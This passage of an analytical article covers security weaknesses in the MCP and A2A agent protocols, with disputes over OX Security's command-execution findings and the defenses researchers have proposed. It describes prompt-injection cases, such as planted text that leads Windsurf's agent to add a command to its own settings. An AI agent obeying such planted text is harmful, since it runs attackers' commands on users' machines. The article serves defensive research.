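1. The SDK runs whatever command the configuration names. If the command doesn't start a tool server, the SDK returns an error, but only after the command has run.
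2. Many applications let untrusted people or text influence the configuration.
3. Nothing in the SDK warns developers that this is dangerous.
4. A change to the official SDKs would protect every application built on them.

OX concludes that the responsibility lies with Anthropic's design and not just with the developers who use it.

Nobody disputes that the SDKs behave this way. OX also showed that several applications expose the configuration, but what an attacker needs beforehand varies considerably.

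| Product | What the attacker needs | How the command gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Letta, a platform for building agents | An account | The web form offers only remote servers, but the service also accepts an altered request that names a local command |
| LangFlow, IBM's tool for building agent workflows | A network connection to it | It gives anyone a session token, which is enough to submit a configuration |
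| Flowise, another workflow builder | Access to its tool server settings | It permits only certain commands, but one of them, `npx`, can run others |
| LiteLLM | An account with permission to add tool servers | It passes the submitted command to the SDK unchecked |
| Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent | Control of text that the agent reads | The agent adds an entry to Windsurf's own MCP settings, and Windsurf runs it |

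In Letta, LangFlow, Flowise and LiteLLM, the attacker submits the configuration directly without having to mislead a model, so these cases resemble mcp-remote more than prompt injection. In Windsurf, planted text misleads the agent into editing the settings file, and the edit then runs as a command. OX Security calls this attack "zero-click". The user is not asked to approve the change, but by OX Security's own description, the user first visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt from it.

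None of the five attacks requires an invalid MCP message. The harmful command runs before the supposed tool server has sent any message. The weakness is in how applications and SDKs start local programs, although OX calls it a protocol flaw. A remote tool server or peer agent can't exploit it by sending messages that the protocol allows, unless an agent changes the settings in response to one of them.

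OX estimates that the problem affects software with more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Downloads are a poor measure of exposure, because they include applications that call the same SDK function but only ever start the one server their developer chose, which an attacker can't exploit. OX's count of over 915 LangFlow instances on the public internet is more informative.

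### Would OX's fixes work?

flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that sharply criticizes Anthropic, lists four changes that OX proposed:

- The SDK would start only programs described in a manifest (a fixed declaration of what to run), not arbitrary commands.
- The SDK would block high-risk programs by default.
- Developers would have to turn on a "dangerous mode" before using a configuration that can vary.
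- Marketplaces would require manifests signed by developers whose identity they had verified.

The dangerous-mode setting would be the easiest to add. It would warn developers while they are writing the risky code, which answers OX's complaint about missing warnings. It would not block an attack on an application whose developer had turned it on.

The Flowise case shows why restricting commands alone is a weak defense. A useful list of allowed commands has to include common ways of starting tool servers, such as `python` and `npx`, but both can run almost anything. A rule that also fixed the arguments would be stronger. OX proposed something close to this, in which users could choose only from commands the developer had configured in advance.

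A manifest has the same advantage as long as the attacker can't write to it. If Windsurf's agent could edit the manifest as easily as it edited the settings file, the attacker would only need to change the planted text. Signed manifests would help with impersonation, but a verified developer can still publish a harmful server. OX reports that nine of 11 MCP registries accepted its malicious test server. A safer SDK would not have changed that result, because a genuine tool server can also contain malicious code.

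OX also overstates its case when it says that protection would spread "instantly" to every application. Developers would first have to adopt the new SDK version, and those who want configurable commands might turn the protection off. Still, one change to the SDK would probably reach more applications than separate reports to their developers. When OX published its table of ten affected products, it marked three as patched. LangFlow's maintainers did not directly acknowledge OX's 11 January 2026 report until 18 March.

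### Anthropic's answer

According to OX, Anthropic called the behavior "expected" and left developers responsible for checking any input they pass to the SDK. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that LangChain, whose widely used library passes configurations to the SDK, gave the same answer. Anthropic later updated its security guidance to advise caution with STDIO.

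ITPro also quotes Anthropic as telling OX, "We do not consider this a valid security vulnerability". Anthropic's reason was that the file change requires the user's explicit permission. This reasoning applies to a code editor that asks before its agent changes a settings file, but not to LangFlow or LiteLLM, where an attacker can submit a configuration over the network without changing any file on the victim's computer.

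The MCP project's consent rules have the same limit. The project's *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server* requires hosts with one-click installation to show the user the exact command and get approval before running it. This protects people from running a stranger's command on their own machines. On a shared web service, however, the person who enters the command may be an attacker, who will approve it and run it on someone else's machine.

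According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, a host and a local STDIO server are not protected from each other, because a malicious server can run code as soon as the host starts it. The policy is sensible for a program that the user chose to run, but it doesn't settle what should happen when a third party chooses the program. *Security Best Practices* comes closer. It describes STDIO as not inherently vulnerable but warns that an attacker who gains access to an intermediary service that starts programs on request can make it run arbitrary commands.

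### ARMO's reply

Hirschberg accepts OX's experiments and the defects it found in individual products but rejects its conclusion about MCP. He argues that OX in effect defines a vulnerability as a settings file with a field that some program runs as a command. By that definition, much of the software developers use every day is vulnerable, including Git, Docker and VS Code. Jupyter, a popular program for data analysis, has used a nearly identical file to start its own components since about 2015.

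Hirschberg asks instead whether untrusted input can reach the command. Git, which tracks changes to code, runs scripts called hooks from a particular folder, and nobody considers that a flaw. The flaw in CVE-2024-32002 was that a malicious project could place its own script in that folder while a user was copying the project.

By this test, the defects in OX's cases are in LangFlow, LiteLLM and the other applications that let untrusted input reach the SDK, because the SDK is meant to run the command its caller supplies. This way of assigning the defects seems right, and it is consistent with the fact that a patch to LiteLLM can fix its vulnerability without any change to MCP.

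The fact that the SDK works as intended doesn't fully answer OX's complaint about its design. Databases also worked as intended when programs inserted user input into SQL commands, but prepared statements gave developers an easier way to avoid the mistake. When so many teams misuse the same function, its designers have good reason to make the safe choice easier, even if the function has no defect. OX's observation that "developers are not security engineers" is a fair argument for better defaults, though it doesn't make the existing ones a vulnerability.

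Hirschberg also ranks the checks that programs make before running commands from a file. He rates MCP in Claude Desktop and Cursor as average because they require approval for each server and a restart. He rates direnv, a tool that loads project settings, higher because it ties approval to a fingerprint of the file's contents and asks again after any change. Some VS Code and Docker features make no check. The comparison is useful for desktop programs but leaves out web services like LangFlow.

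Hirschberg and OX agree more than their articles' titles suggest. Hirschberg says these older designs assumed a person would review each file before a program acted on it, and that agents break this assumption because they can write the files themselves after reading planted text. He therefore wants stronger checks on every such file. The subject also remains open within the MCP project. Model Context Protocol lists the isolation of STDIO processes among the topics its security group shares with its transports group.

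Attackers have already exploited a closely related defect in LiteLLM, which let users test a tool server before saving it. The test accepted a complete configuration, so any user with an account could run commands on the machine. In June 2026, The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Flaw CVE-2026-42271 Exploited in the Wild, Chains to Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added the defect to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack. The attacks support OX's warning that the pattern is dangerous in practice. LiteLLM fixed the defect in version 1.83.7, which supports Hirschberg's view of where the defect lies.

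### Do CVEs suit design gaps?

A CVE works best when a defect belongs to an identifiable product and a range of versions. A customer can check which version of mcp-remote is on a machine and know whether it needs the patch. Request forgery also fits the CVE system when a server fails to check an address it should have checked. Vulners' *CVE-2026-12774* (2026) records one such defect in the part of LiteLLM that tests connections to tool servers.

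Prompt injection fits standard vulnerability reporting less well than code-execution flaws do, because it affects every agent that reads untrusted text and no version of a language model reliably prevents it. The usual severity rating also rates attack complexity only as low or high. It has no field for recording that an attack succeeds once in 20 attempts, or that its damage depends on which tools the user has connected.

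Assigning a CVE can still make sense when a particular product failed to contain an injection. Windsurf received CVE-2026-30615 for the attack in which its agent adds a command to its own settings. Its developer could require approval for such changes, and the CVE could then list a fixed version, even though the model could still follow planted text.

OX Security's count shows why CVE totals are weak evidence of a design flaw. OX advertises ten CVEs, and Computing's *Flaw in Anthropic’s MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim* repeats the figure. But OX's table contains only nine different identifiers, because CVE-2026-33224 appears beside both Bisheng and Jaaz. OX's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists that identifier for Bisheng, so the Jaaz entry is probably a mistake. All ten rows concern applications rather than the SDK or the protocol itself.

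CVE records can also be late or wrong. OX reported the LiteLLM defect CVE-2026-30623 in April, but Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026) shows that the official record appeared only on 15 July. The record's vendor, product and version fields contain "n/a", so scanning software that relies on them would not recognize an affected installation.

The severity of that defect is also doubtful. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026) rates it 9.8, and SentinelOne infers from the rating that an attacker needs no account. However, LiteLLM (2026) says the attacker needs an account with permission to create tool servers. If an ordinary account is required and everything else stays the same, the standard formula gives a score of 8.8.

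How a developer defines intended behavior also affects whether a report leads to a fix. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* describes three responses to its reports on MCP software. The maintainers of kubectl-mcp-server patched the problem. The team behind Archon OS said its program was only a local app for now. Microsoft replied that its MarkItDown server was "working as designed".

A flaw in a protocol can still have a CVE. CVE-2023-44487, for example, covers a weakness in the web protocol HTTP/2 that many server programs shared. The MCP project's security policy also allows reports of flaws in the specification and provides for joint advisories when several SDKs have the same problem.

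Some developers may already have added the conversation ownership check that the A2A specification lacks, and a CVE covering every A2A program would wrongly flag theirs. Operators would learn more from an advisory for the specification and separate CVEs for the programs that lack the check.

A vulnerability scanner would miss many dangerous agents. It can find an outdated copy of mcp-remote, but it won't find a CVE for an HR agent that has permission to read salaries and send email while it processes job applications.

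## Repairs to the protocols and to the systems around them

Researchers have proposed repairs for most of the trust assumptions that these attacks exploit. Some repairs let a receiver check who sent a message or who owns a conversation. Others limit what an agent can do after reading text that may be hostile.

| What the receiver takes on trust | Proposed repair | What a hostile sender can still do |
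|---|---|---|
| A server is the one it claims to be | Certificates and authenticated messages | Send harmful text under its own name |
| Every tool on an accepted server is acceptable | A list of permitted tools for each server | Misuse a permitted tool |
| A client may join any conversation it can name | A recorded owner for each A2A conversation | Plant text in a conversation the owner has shared |
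| A request for credentials comes from the agent that needs them | A signed delegation chain | Ask for credentials under its own name |
| A peer has the skills on its Agent Card | Attestation by a third party | Do poor work or keep a copy of the data |
| A server's text affects only that server's tools | Isolation between servers | Mislead the model about the server's own tools |
| Text that a model reads will not redirect the agent | Tracking where data came from | Supply false data |

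### Certificates for tool servers

An MCP server describes its own capabilities, and nobody confirms the description. Maloyan and Namiot propose AttestMCP, an extension to MCP that would require a server to have a certificate from an authority the host trusts. The certificate would list the server's name, the kinds of capability it may offer, the issuer and an expiry date. Companies that make hosts, such as Anthropic and Cursor, would run the authorities and accept each other's certificates. To get a certificate, a commercial operator would prove control of a web domain, and an open-source developer would prove control of an account on a package registry such as npm.

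Each message would also carry the time, a random number used only once, and a code computed with a secret key. The receiver recomputes the code, and a mismatch shows someone has altered the message. The receiver also rejects messages more than 30 seconds old and any that repeat a recent random number, so an attacker can't record a valid message and send it again. An origin tag on each sampling prompt names the server that sent it, so the host can tell the prompt from the user's words.

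In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, AttestMCP reduced the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4% and typically added 8.3 milliseconds per message. It helped least against instructions in retrieved content, where the rate fell from 47.8% to 18.4%.

AttestMCP also requires the user's consent before data passes between servers, and Maloyan and Namiot didn't test its parts separately, so it is unclear which parts produced these results. Certificates and message codes don't change the words a model reads, so they can't explain why a model would stop obeying a planted sentence from an approved server. Maloyan and Namiot also didn't try attacks designed to get around AttestMCP.

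The design has gaps too. The sample certificate contains no public key, and the paper doesn't explain how the host and server agree on the secret key. A host needs something like these to know that the server presenting a certificate is its rightful holder. The capabilities are also very broad, so a certificate that permits "tools" covers both a calculator and a tool that deletes files.

Adoption may be the harder problem. A host could reject unsigned servers, ask the user about them, or accept them with a warning. Maloyan and Namiot expect users to choose the warning if most servers remain unsigned, which would remove much of the benefit. In their survey of 127 installation guides for MCP servers, 73% told users to run code directly from a GitHub address without checking its integrity.

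### Permission for each tool

Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, treats accepting a server and accepting its tools as separate decisions. Metere's company, Enclawed, wanted its agent to use Google's Gmail server without having access to every tool on it, since one might delete the whole mailbox.

Under this scheme, a server publishes a signed document at a fixed web address. The document identifies the server and gives the most sensitive class of data it may handle. Before the first tool call, the host checks that the signing key is on its own list of trusted keys, that the key's owner may vouch for that class, and that the signature is valid. It then compares the server's level, *s*, with the level the task requires, *r*, and continues only if

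rank(s) ≥ rank(r)

A hospital could rank patient records above internal memos, for example, and keep the records away from a server cleared only for memos.

The host also keeps a list of permitted tools for each server. It blocks calls to any other tool before the request leaves the machine, even if the server advertises the tool and the model tries to call it. A log records each decision, with entries linked so that later tampering is detectable.

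Metere used a small language model, Llama 3.2, to generate 27,025 different tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and the host rejected them all. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the host accepts only exact tool names and valid signatures, so a correct program should reject every one of these inputs. The tests show that the code works but don't measure how much safer an agent becomes. A separate, smaller suite of adversarial tests exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which could accept a valid document from the wrong web address.

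Google doesn't publish a signed document of this kind, so Metere's live test with Gmail relied on a locally signed configuration and the list of permitted tools, and it didn't test the attestation itself.

A list of permitted names also can't stop a server from changing what a tool does while keeping its name. Metere leaves such changes to separate monitoring and acknowledges that the scheme doesn't restrict what an accepted server does with its permitted tools, so it would have done little against `postmark-mcp`.

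### Three additions to A2A

Lotfi and colleagues propose a repair for each of the three A2A weaknesses they describe in detail. In the simplest, an agent records the client that started each conversation as its owner and refuses any other client the owner hasn't authorized. The outside contractor who attached the payroll department's conversation identifier would then receive an error. Ordinary messages would need no new field, but developers would have to give owners a way to share a conversation with another client.

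The second repair is a signed record of delegation. In the travel example, the airline's agent needs access to an employee's frequent-flyer account, and its request passes through a travel agency's agent and the company's assistant. Lotfi and colleagues suggest a token based on OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an existing standard. Its main fields might look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "employee-17",
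  "aud": "frequent-flyer-service",
  "act": {
    "sub": "airline-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agency-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "company-assistant" }
    }
  }
}
```

The first `sub` names the employee, and `aud` names the service that should accept the token. The `act` fields list the agents, starting with the current one. The employee could now see that the airline's agent wants access and that the request came through the agency.

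The credential would also work only for the agent that needs it. One method is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), in which an agent proves with each request that it holds a particular private key. The agency's agent could still copy the credential but couldn't use it without the airline's key.

This works only if every agent passes the record on and each company trusts the others' token issuers. The record also shows the client which subcontractors a vendor uses, although A2A's principle of opaque execution lets vendors keep their methods private. A hostile agency could still ask for the credential in its own name, but the employee would know who was asking.

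The third repair is to have an independent body sign a time-limited statement that a particular agent has a particular skill. Clients would check the statement before delegating a sensitive task, using the body's public key, which they would have to get from a source they already trust, not from the Agent Card.

Lotfi and colleagues don't identify a body that could test an agent's ability to review contracts, and the statement wouldn't cover how the agent behaves while it runs. A vendor could replace the software after the agent passes the test. Nobody has assessed whether these three changes would work with existing A2A programs.

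### The limits of a valid signature

A message's signature identifies its sender but doesn't show whether the model should comply with it. In the GitHub incident that Wallarm describes, a stranger's planted text reached an agent through GitHub's genuine server. If GitHub had signed every message, the signatures would have been valid and the model would have read the same instructions. The research assistant in Unit 42's demonstration could also have signed each of its questions.

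Identity still lets a host block a server it has caught misbehaving, and lets investigators find out who ran it. It also makes impersonation harder. The developer of `postmark-mcp` might have obtained a certificate for an npm account but not for Postmark's domain, although this would have helped only users who noticed the difference.

A stronger check verifies the software as well as its publisher. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's operator can't read or alter. In remote attestation, the processor signs a hash of the loaded code, and a client compares it with the hash of the version it expects. This could reveal that an operator had replaced a server's program after an audit.

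However, it can't show that the audited program is safe. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that such evidence doesn't prove that a policy is the right one. It also cites TEE.fail, an attack that extracted signing keys from fully patched systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a dishonest operator has but a remote hacker usually lacks.

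Attestation is harder still when agents delegate to each other, because each may run on different hardware under a different company's control. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) lists attestation across delegation chains as an open problem and finds no established framework that protects an agent system end to end.

### Isolation between servers

A host can also stop one server's text from influencing calls to another server. Maloyan and Namiot measured the protection this provides and its drawbacks.

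| Rule for data passing between servers | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| The user approves each transfer | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| No transfers | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Asking the user reduces the attack success rate by 29.6 points and task completion by 6.8 points. A complete ban lowers the attack success rate by another 23 points, but it also lowers completion by another 25.6 points because many ordinary tasks need several servers. For example, an agent might have to read a database's settings from a file before querying the database. A ban may suit an agent with a few separate jobs, but it would make a general assistant much less useful.

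AttestMCP uses the middle option by default, yet Maloyan and Namiot report that 8.7% of attacks across servers succeed under AttestMCP, the same rate as for a complete ban. They don't explain the match. Certificates and origin tags may have stopped the remaining attacks, or the test may have used a complete ban. If it did, AttestMCP's security results should be paired with a task completion rate of about 62%, not 87%. Replacing 8.7% with 31.7% would raise the unweighted average over their four kinds of attack from about 13% to 19%.

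The middle option also depends on users reading the prompts, as Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge. Suppose users approve a share *a* of the transfers without looking, and an unread prompt gives no protection. The attack success rate is then roughly

31.7% + 29.6% × a

In Anthropic's experiment, 86.4% of testers did not refuse a dangerous command. If users were equally careless here, the rate would be about 57%, close to the rate without isolation. The two experiments differ too much for this figure to be a forecast, but it shows how much of the benefit depends on users paying attention.

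### Tracking where data came from

Isolation between servers is crude because it treats a harmless number and a planted instruction alike. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that instead tracks each piece of data and restricts how the agent may use it.

Suppose an employee asks the HR agent to acknowledge new job applications. Under CaMeL, the work proceeds in four steps:

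1. A first model sees the employee's request but none of the CVs. It writes a short program that gets each applicant's email address and sends a standard reply.
2. A second model reads each CV and returns the address. This model has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each value with its sources and permitted readers.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy and blocks the call or asks the user if the policy doesn't allow it.

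An attacker who puts a request for the pay spreadsheet in a CV can't add a step to the program, because the first model wrote the program before any model read the CV. The attacker can still make the second model return a false address. The labels limit the damage by marking the address as text from a CV, so the policy can forbid sending confidential files to it.

Labels also carry over when the program combines data. If it makes a new value *z* from *x* and *y*, the sources, *S*, and permitted readers, *R*, become

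S(z) = S(x) ∪ S(y) and R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

A summary based on a CV and the pay spreadsheet therefore counts as coming from both, and only people who may read both can receive it.

CaMeL is closer to a prepared statement than any defense that relies on the model's judgment, because its interpreter enforces the rules even if a model obeys the attacker. On the AgentDojo benchmark, it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for a system without the defense, and used nearly three times as many tokens as that system in a typical task. Someone also has to write the policies, and a policy that often requires the user's approval brings back the problem of careless approval.

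The design works poorly when the agent needs to follow a document, such as an installation manual, because the first model can't plan steps it hasn't seen. It also doesn't ensure that data is true, so the agent may still act on a false report within its plan.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) extends the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent normally looks at the screen before choosing each action, so a plan written in advance by a trusted model needs branches for what the screen might show. Agents restricted to these plans kept at most 57% of the performance of leading unrestricted systems. Fixing the plan in advance also wasn't enough to stop attacks, because attackers could change what appeared on the screen to steer an agent into the wrong branch of a valid plan.

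A host's developer can build this kind of tracking without changing MCP. Delegation over A2A is harder to track because the labels stop at the first agent. If a peer returns a summary without a reliable record of its sources, the client has to treat the whole summary as the peer's text.

### What the July 2026 revision closes

MCP's July 2026 revision mostly strengthened identity and login. One change addresses a mix-up that can occur when a client works with both an honest authorization server and a hostile one. The user starts a login with the hostile server, which redirects the browser to the honest server. The honest server issues a login code, but the client believes the code came from the hostile server and sends it there.

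The new check on the issuer's name stops this if the honest server puts its name in the response. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, servers SHOULD include it but don't have to, so a client may have no name to check. Clients must also store credentials under the name of the server that issued them and register again if a tool server switches to a different issuer.

The revision also changes how a tool server requests information from the user. The server now ends its reply with the request, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. The maintainers have deprecated sampling and advise server developers to connect to a model provider directly. They have also deprecated an option that let a server request context from all connected servers. Hosts may keep these features during the transition, so the deprecation doesn't yet protect users of a host that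 still offers them.

None of these changes helps a model decide whether to trust a tool description or result. The revision also leaves application state, such as a shopping basket, to developers. The model repeats an identifier, called a handle, between calls. Model Context Protocol presents it as an advantage that the model can see the handle, because the model can then pass it from one tool to another.

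### What critics say it opens

Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that this visibility is dangerous, because a planted instruction could get the model to reveal a handle, which an attacker could then use to enter someone else's work. The security company Akamai also raises a concern about handles that an attacker could guess, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (2026).

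The risk is real, but a handle works as a credential only if the server accepts it from anyone who presents it. A shopping server can record who owns each basket and reject any other customer, even one with the right handle. The problem closely resembles the one with A2A's conversation identifiers and has the same repair. Kale also overstates how much protection the old sessions gave, since under MCP's earlier security guidance, servers were already not supposed to use sessions for authentication.

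Other criticisms concern features that are new or more prominent:

- MCP Apps let a server display interactive pages inside the host. If a server stores an attacker's script and later shows it to another user, the script runs in that page. The host confines the page to a sandbox, which limits the damage.
- An attacker could name a harmless tool in a request's header, which network equipment uses to filter requests, and call a different tool in the body. This works only if the server skips the required comparison of the two.
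- Developers can copy a tool's parameters into headers. If one of them is a password, every proxy and log along the route may record it.
- A client can start a long, expensive task with one cheap request and then disconnect, which lets an attacker exhaust a server's resources.

Most of these are defects that developers are likely to introduce when implementing the specification, not gaps in the specification itself. Akamai also credits the revision with removing session hijacking and unsolicited server prompts. The revision made parts of the protocol safer but gave developers more security work, which some will get wrong.

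### Advice for developers and operators

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group with contributors from Google, IBM, Anthropic and other companies, approved recommendations in January 2026 that cover almost forty threats. CoSAI considers only seven of these threats specific to MCP, so many of the recommendations are ordinary security practice.

CoSAI recommends short-lived access tokens with only the permissions a task needs. A tool server that calls another service should exchange the user's token for a new one that records who is acting for whom. Each tool should also do one narrow job. A database tool that runs a prepared statement is safer than one that accepts any SQL command, because a misled model can change only the values in the statement.

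Organizations should install only approved servers, check their code signatures, and run them in a sandbox. CoSAI warns that the containers that developers commonly use aren't a strong security boundary on their own. It also recommends protected hardware with remote attestation, but acknowledges that this doesn't fix vulnerabilities in the code that runs there.

Logs should record each tool call, its parameters and the prompt that led to it. Recording the prompt would help with attacks that otherwise leave only valid calls in the log, but it requires the host to store potentially sensitive text. CoSAI also suggests that companies lock the setting that keeps approval prompts on, but warns against relying on those prompts alone.

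Parts of this advice are already out of date. CoSAI, writing for the 2025 revisions, recommended Dynamic Client Registration, which lets clients register themselves with an authorization server. MCP deprecated that method in July in favor of metadata documents that clients publish about themselves.

The US National Security Agency gives similar advice in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). It recommends a proxy that permits outgoing connections only to specified addresses. It also recommends separate groups of tools for public and sensitive data, which would help keep a public weather service out of a session with health records. The agency recommends signing messages too, but it doesn't treat signatures as enough, since it advises treating even the output of vetted tools as untrusted.

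### Protocol rules or enforcement in the host

The NSA calls MCP "underspecified" and says its security depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". Several researchers want binding rules for this reason. Lotfi and colleagues argue that a delegation record works only if every agent carries it, so one careless participant can break the chain for everyone else. Metere similarly argues that a signed server attestation is useful only to hosts that understand its format, and that only MCP's maintainers can establish a common one.

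Maloyan and Namiot also point out that hosts could label sampling prompts from servers even without a new rule, but that none of the three hosts they inspected did so.

MCP's maintainers prefer to put many safeguards outside the protocol. In their post on tool annotations, they advise client developers to keep "actual safety guarantees in deterministic controls", such as network rules and sandboxes. The project's security policy applies the same principle to local servers, making anyone who runs one with reduced privileges responsible for enforcing that isolation.

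This position is strongest when the danger depends on the whole session. The host can detect that the agent also has access to pay data and outgoing mail, but a tool server can't. Even a perfectly specified message can't establish whether the user wants a particular file sent to a particular recipient.

The position is weaker where separate programs have to agree. A host can't enforce who owns a conversation stored on another company's agent, and it can't reconstruct a delegation chain if earlier agents recorded nothing. Repairs for these problems belong in the protocols. The two sides are therefore often arguing about different problems, and a secure system needs both kinds of repair.

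To track where text came from, the protocol has to carry a record of its origin between agents, and the host has to use that record to decide what the text may influence. A hostile peer can falsify the record, so a host should let an unverified record make its rules stricter but never looser.

Mandatory rules also have drawbacks. If a few large companies issued the certificates that every server needed, they could decide which servers people may use, and volunteers might struggle to get approval. Optional rules avoid this but leave many servers unverified. A reasonable compromise is to require attestation only for sensitive work. Lotfi and colleagues propose this for skills, and Metere's software can either warn about an unverified server or block it.

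MCP's next changes will probably focus on identity. According to its August 2026 roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026), authorization is still designed for a person who approves access in a browser, which doesn't suit agents that act while the user is away. The maintainers plan to finish DPoP and define a standard way for agents to identify themselves and delegate narrower permissions. None of the roadmap's five priority areas covers whether tool descriptions are true or how to label where text came from, and proposals outside those areas will wait longer for review. For now, protection against hostile text will depend mainly on the people who build and configure hosts.
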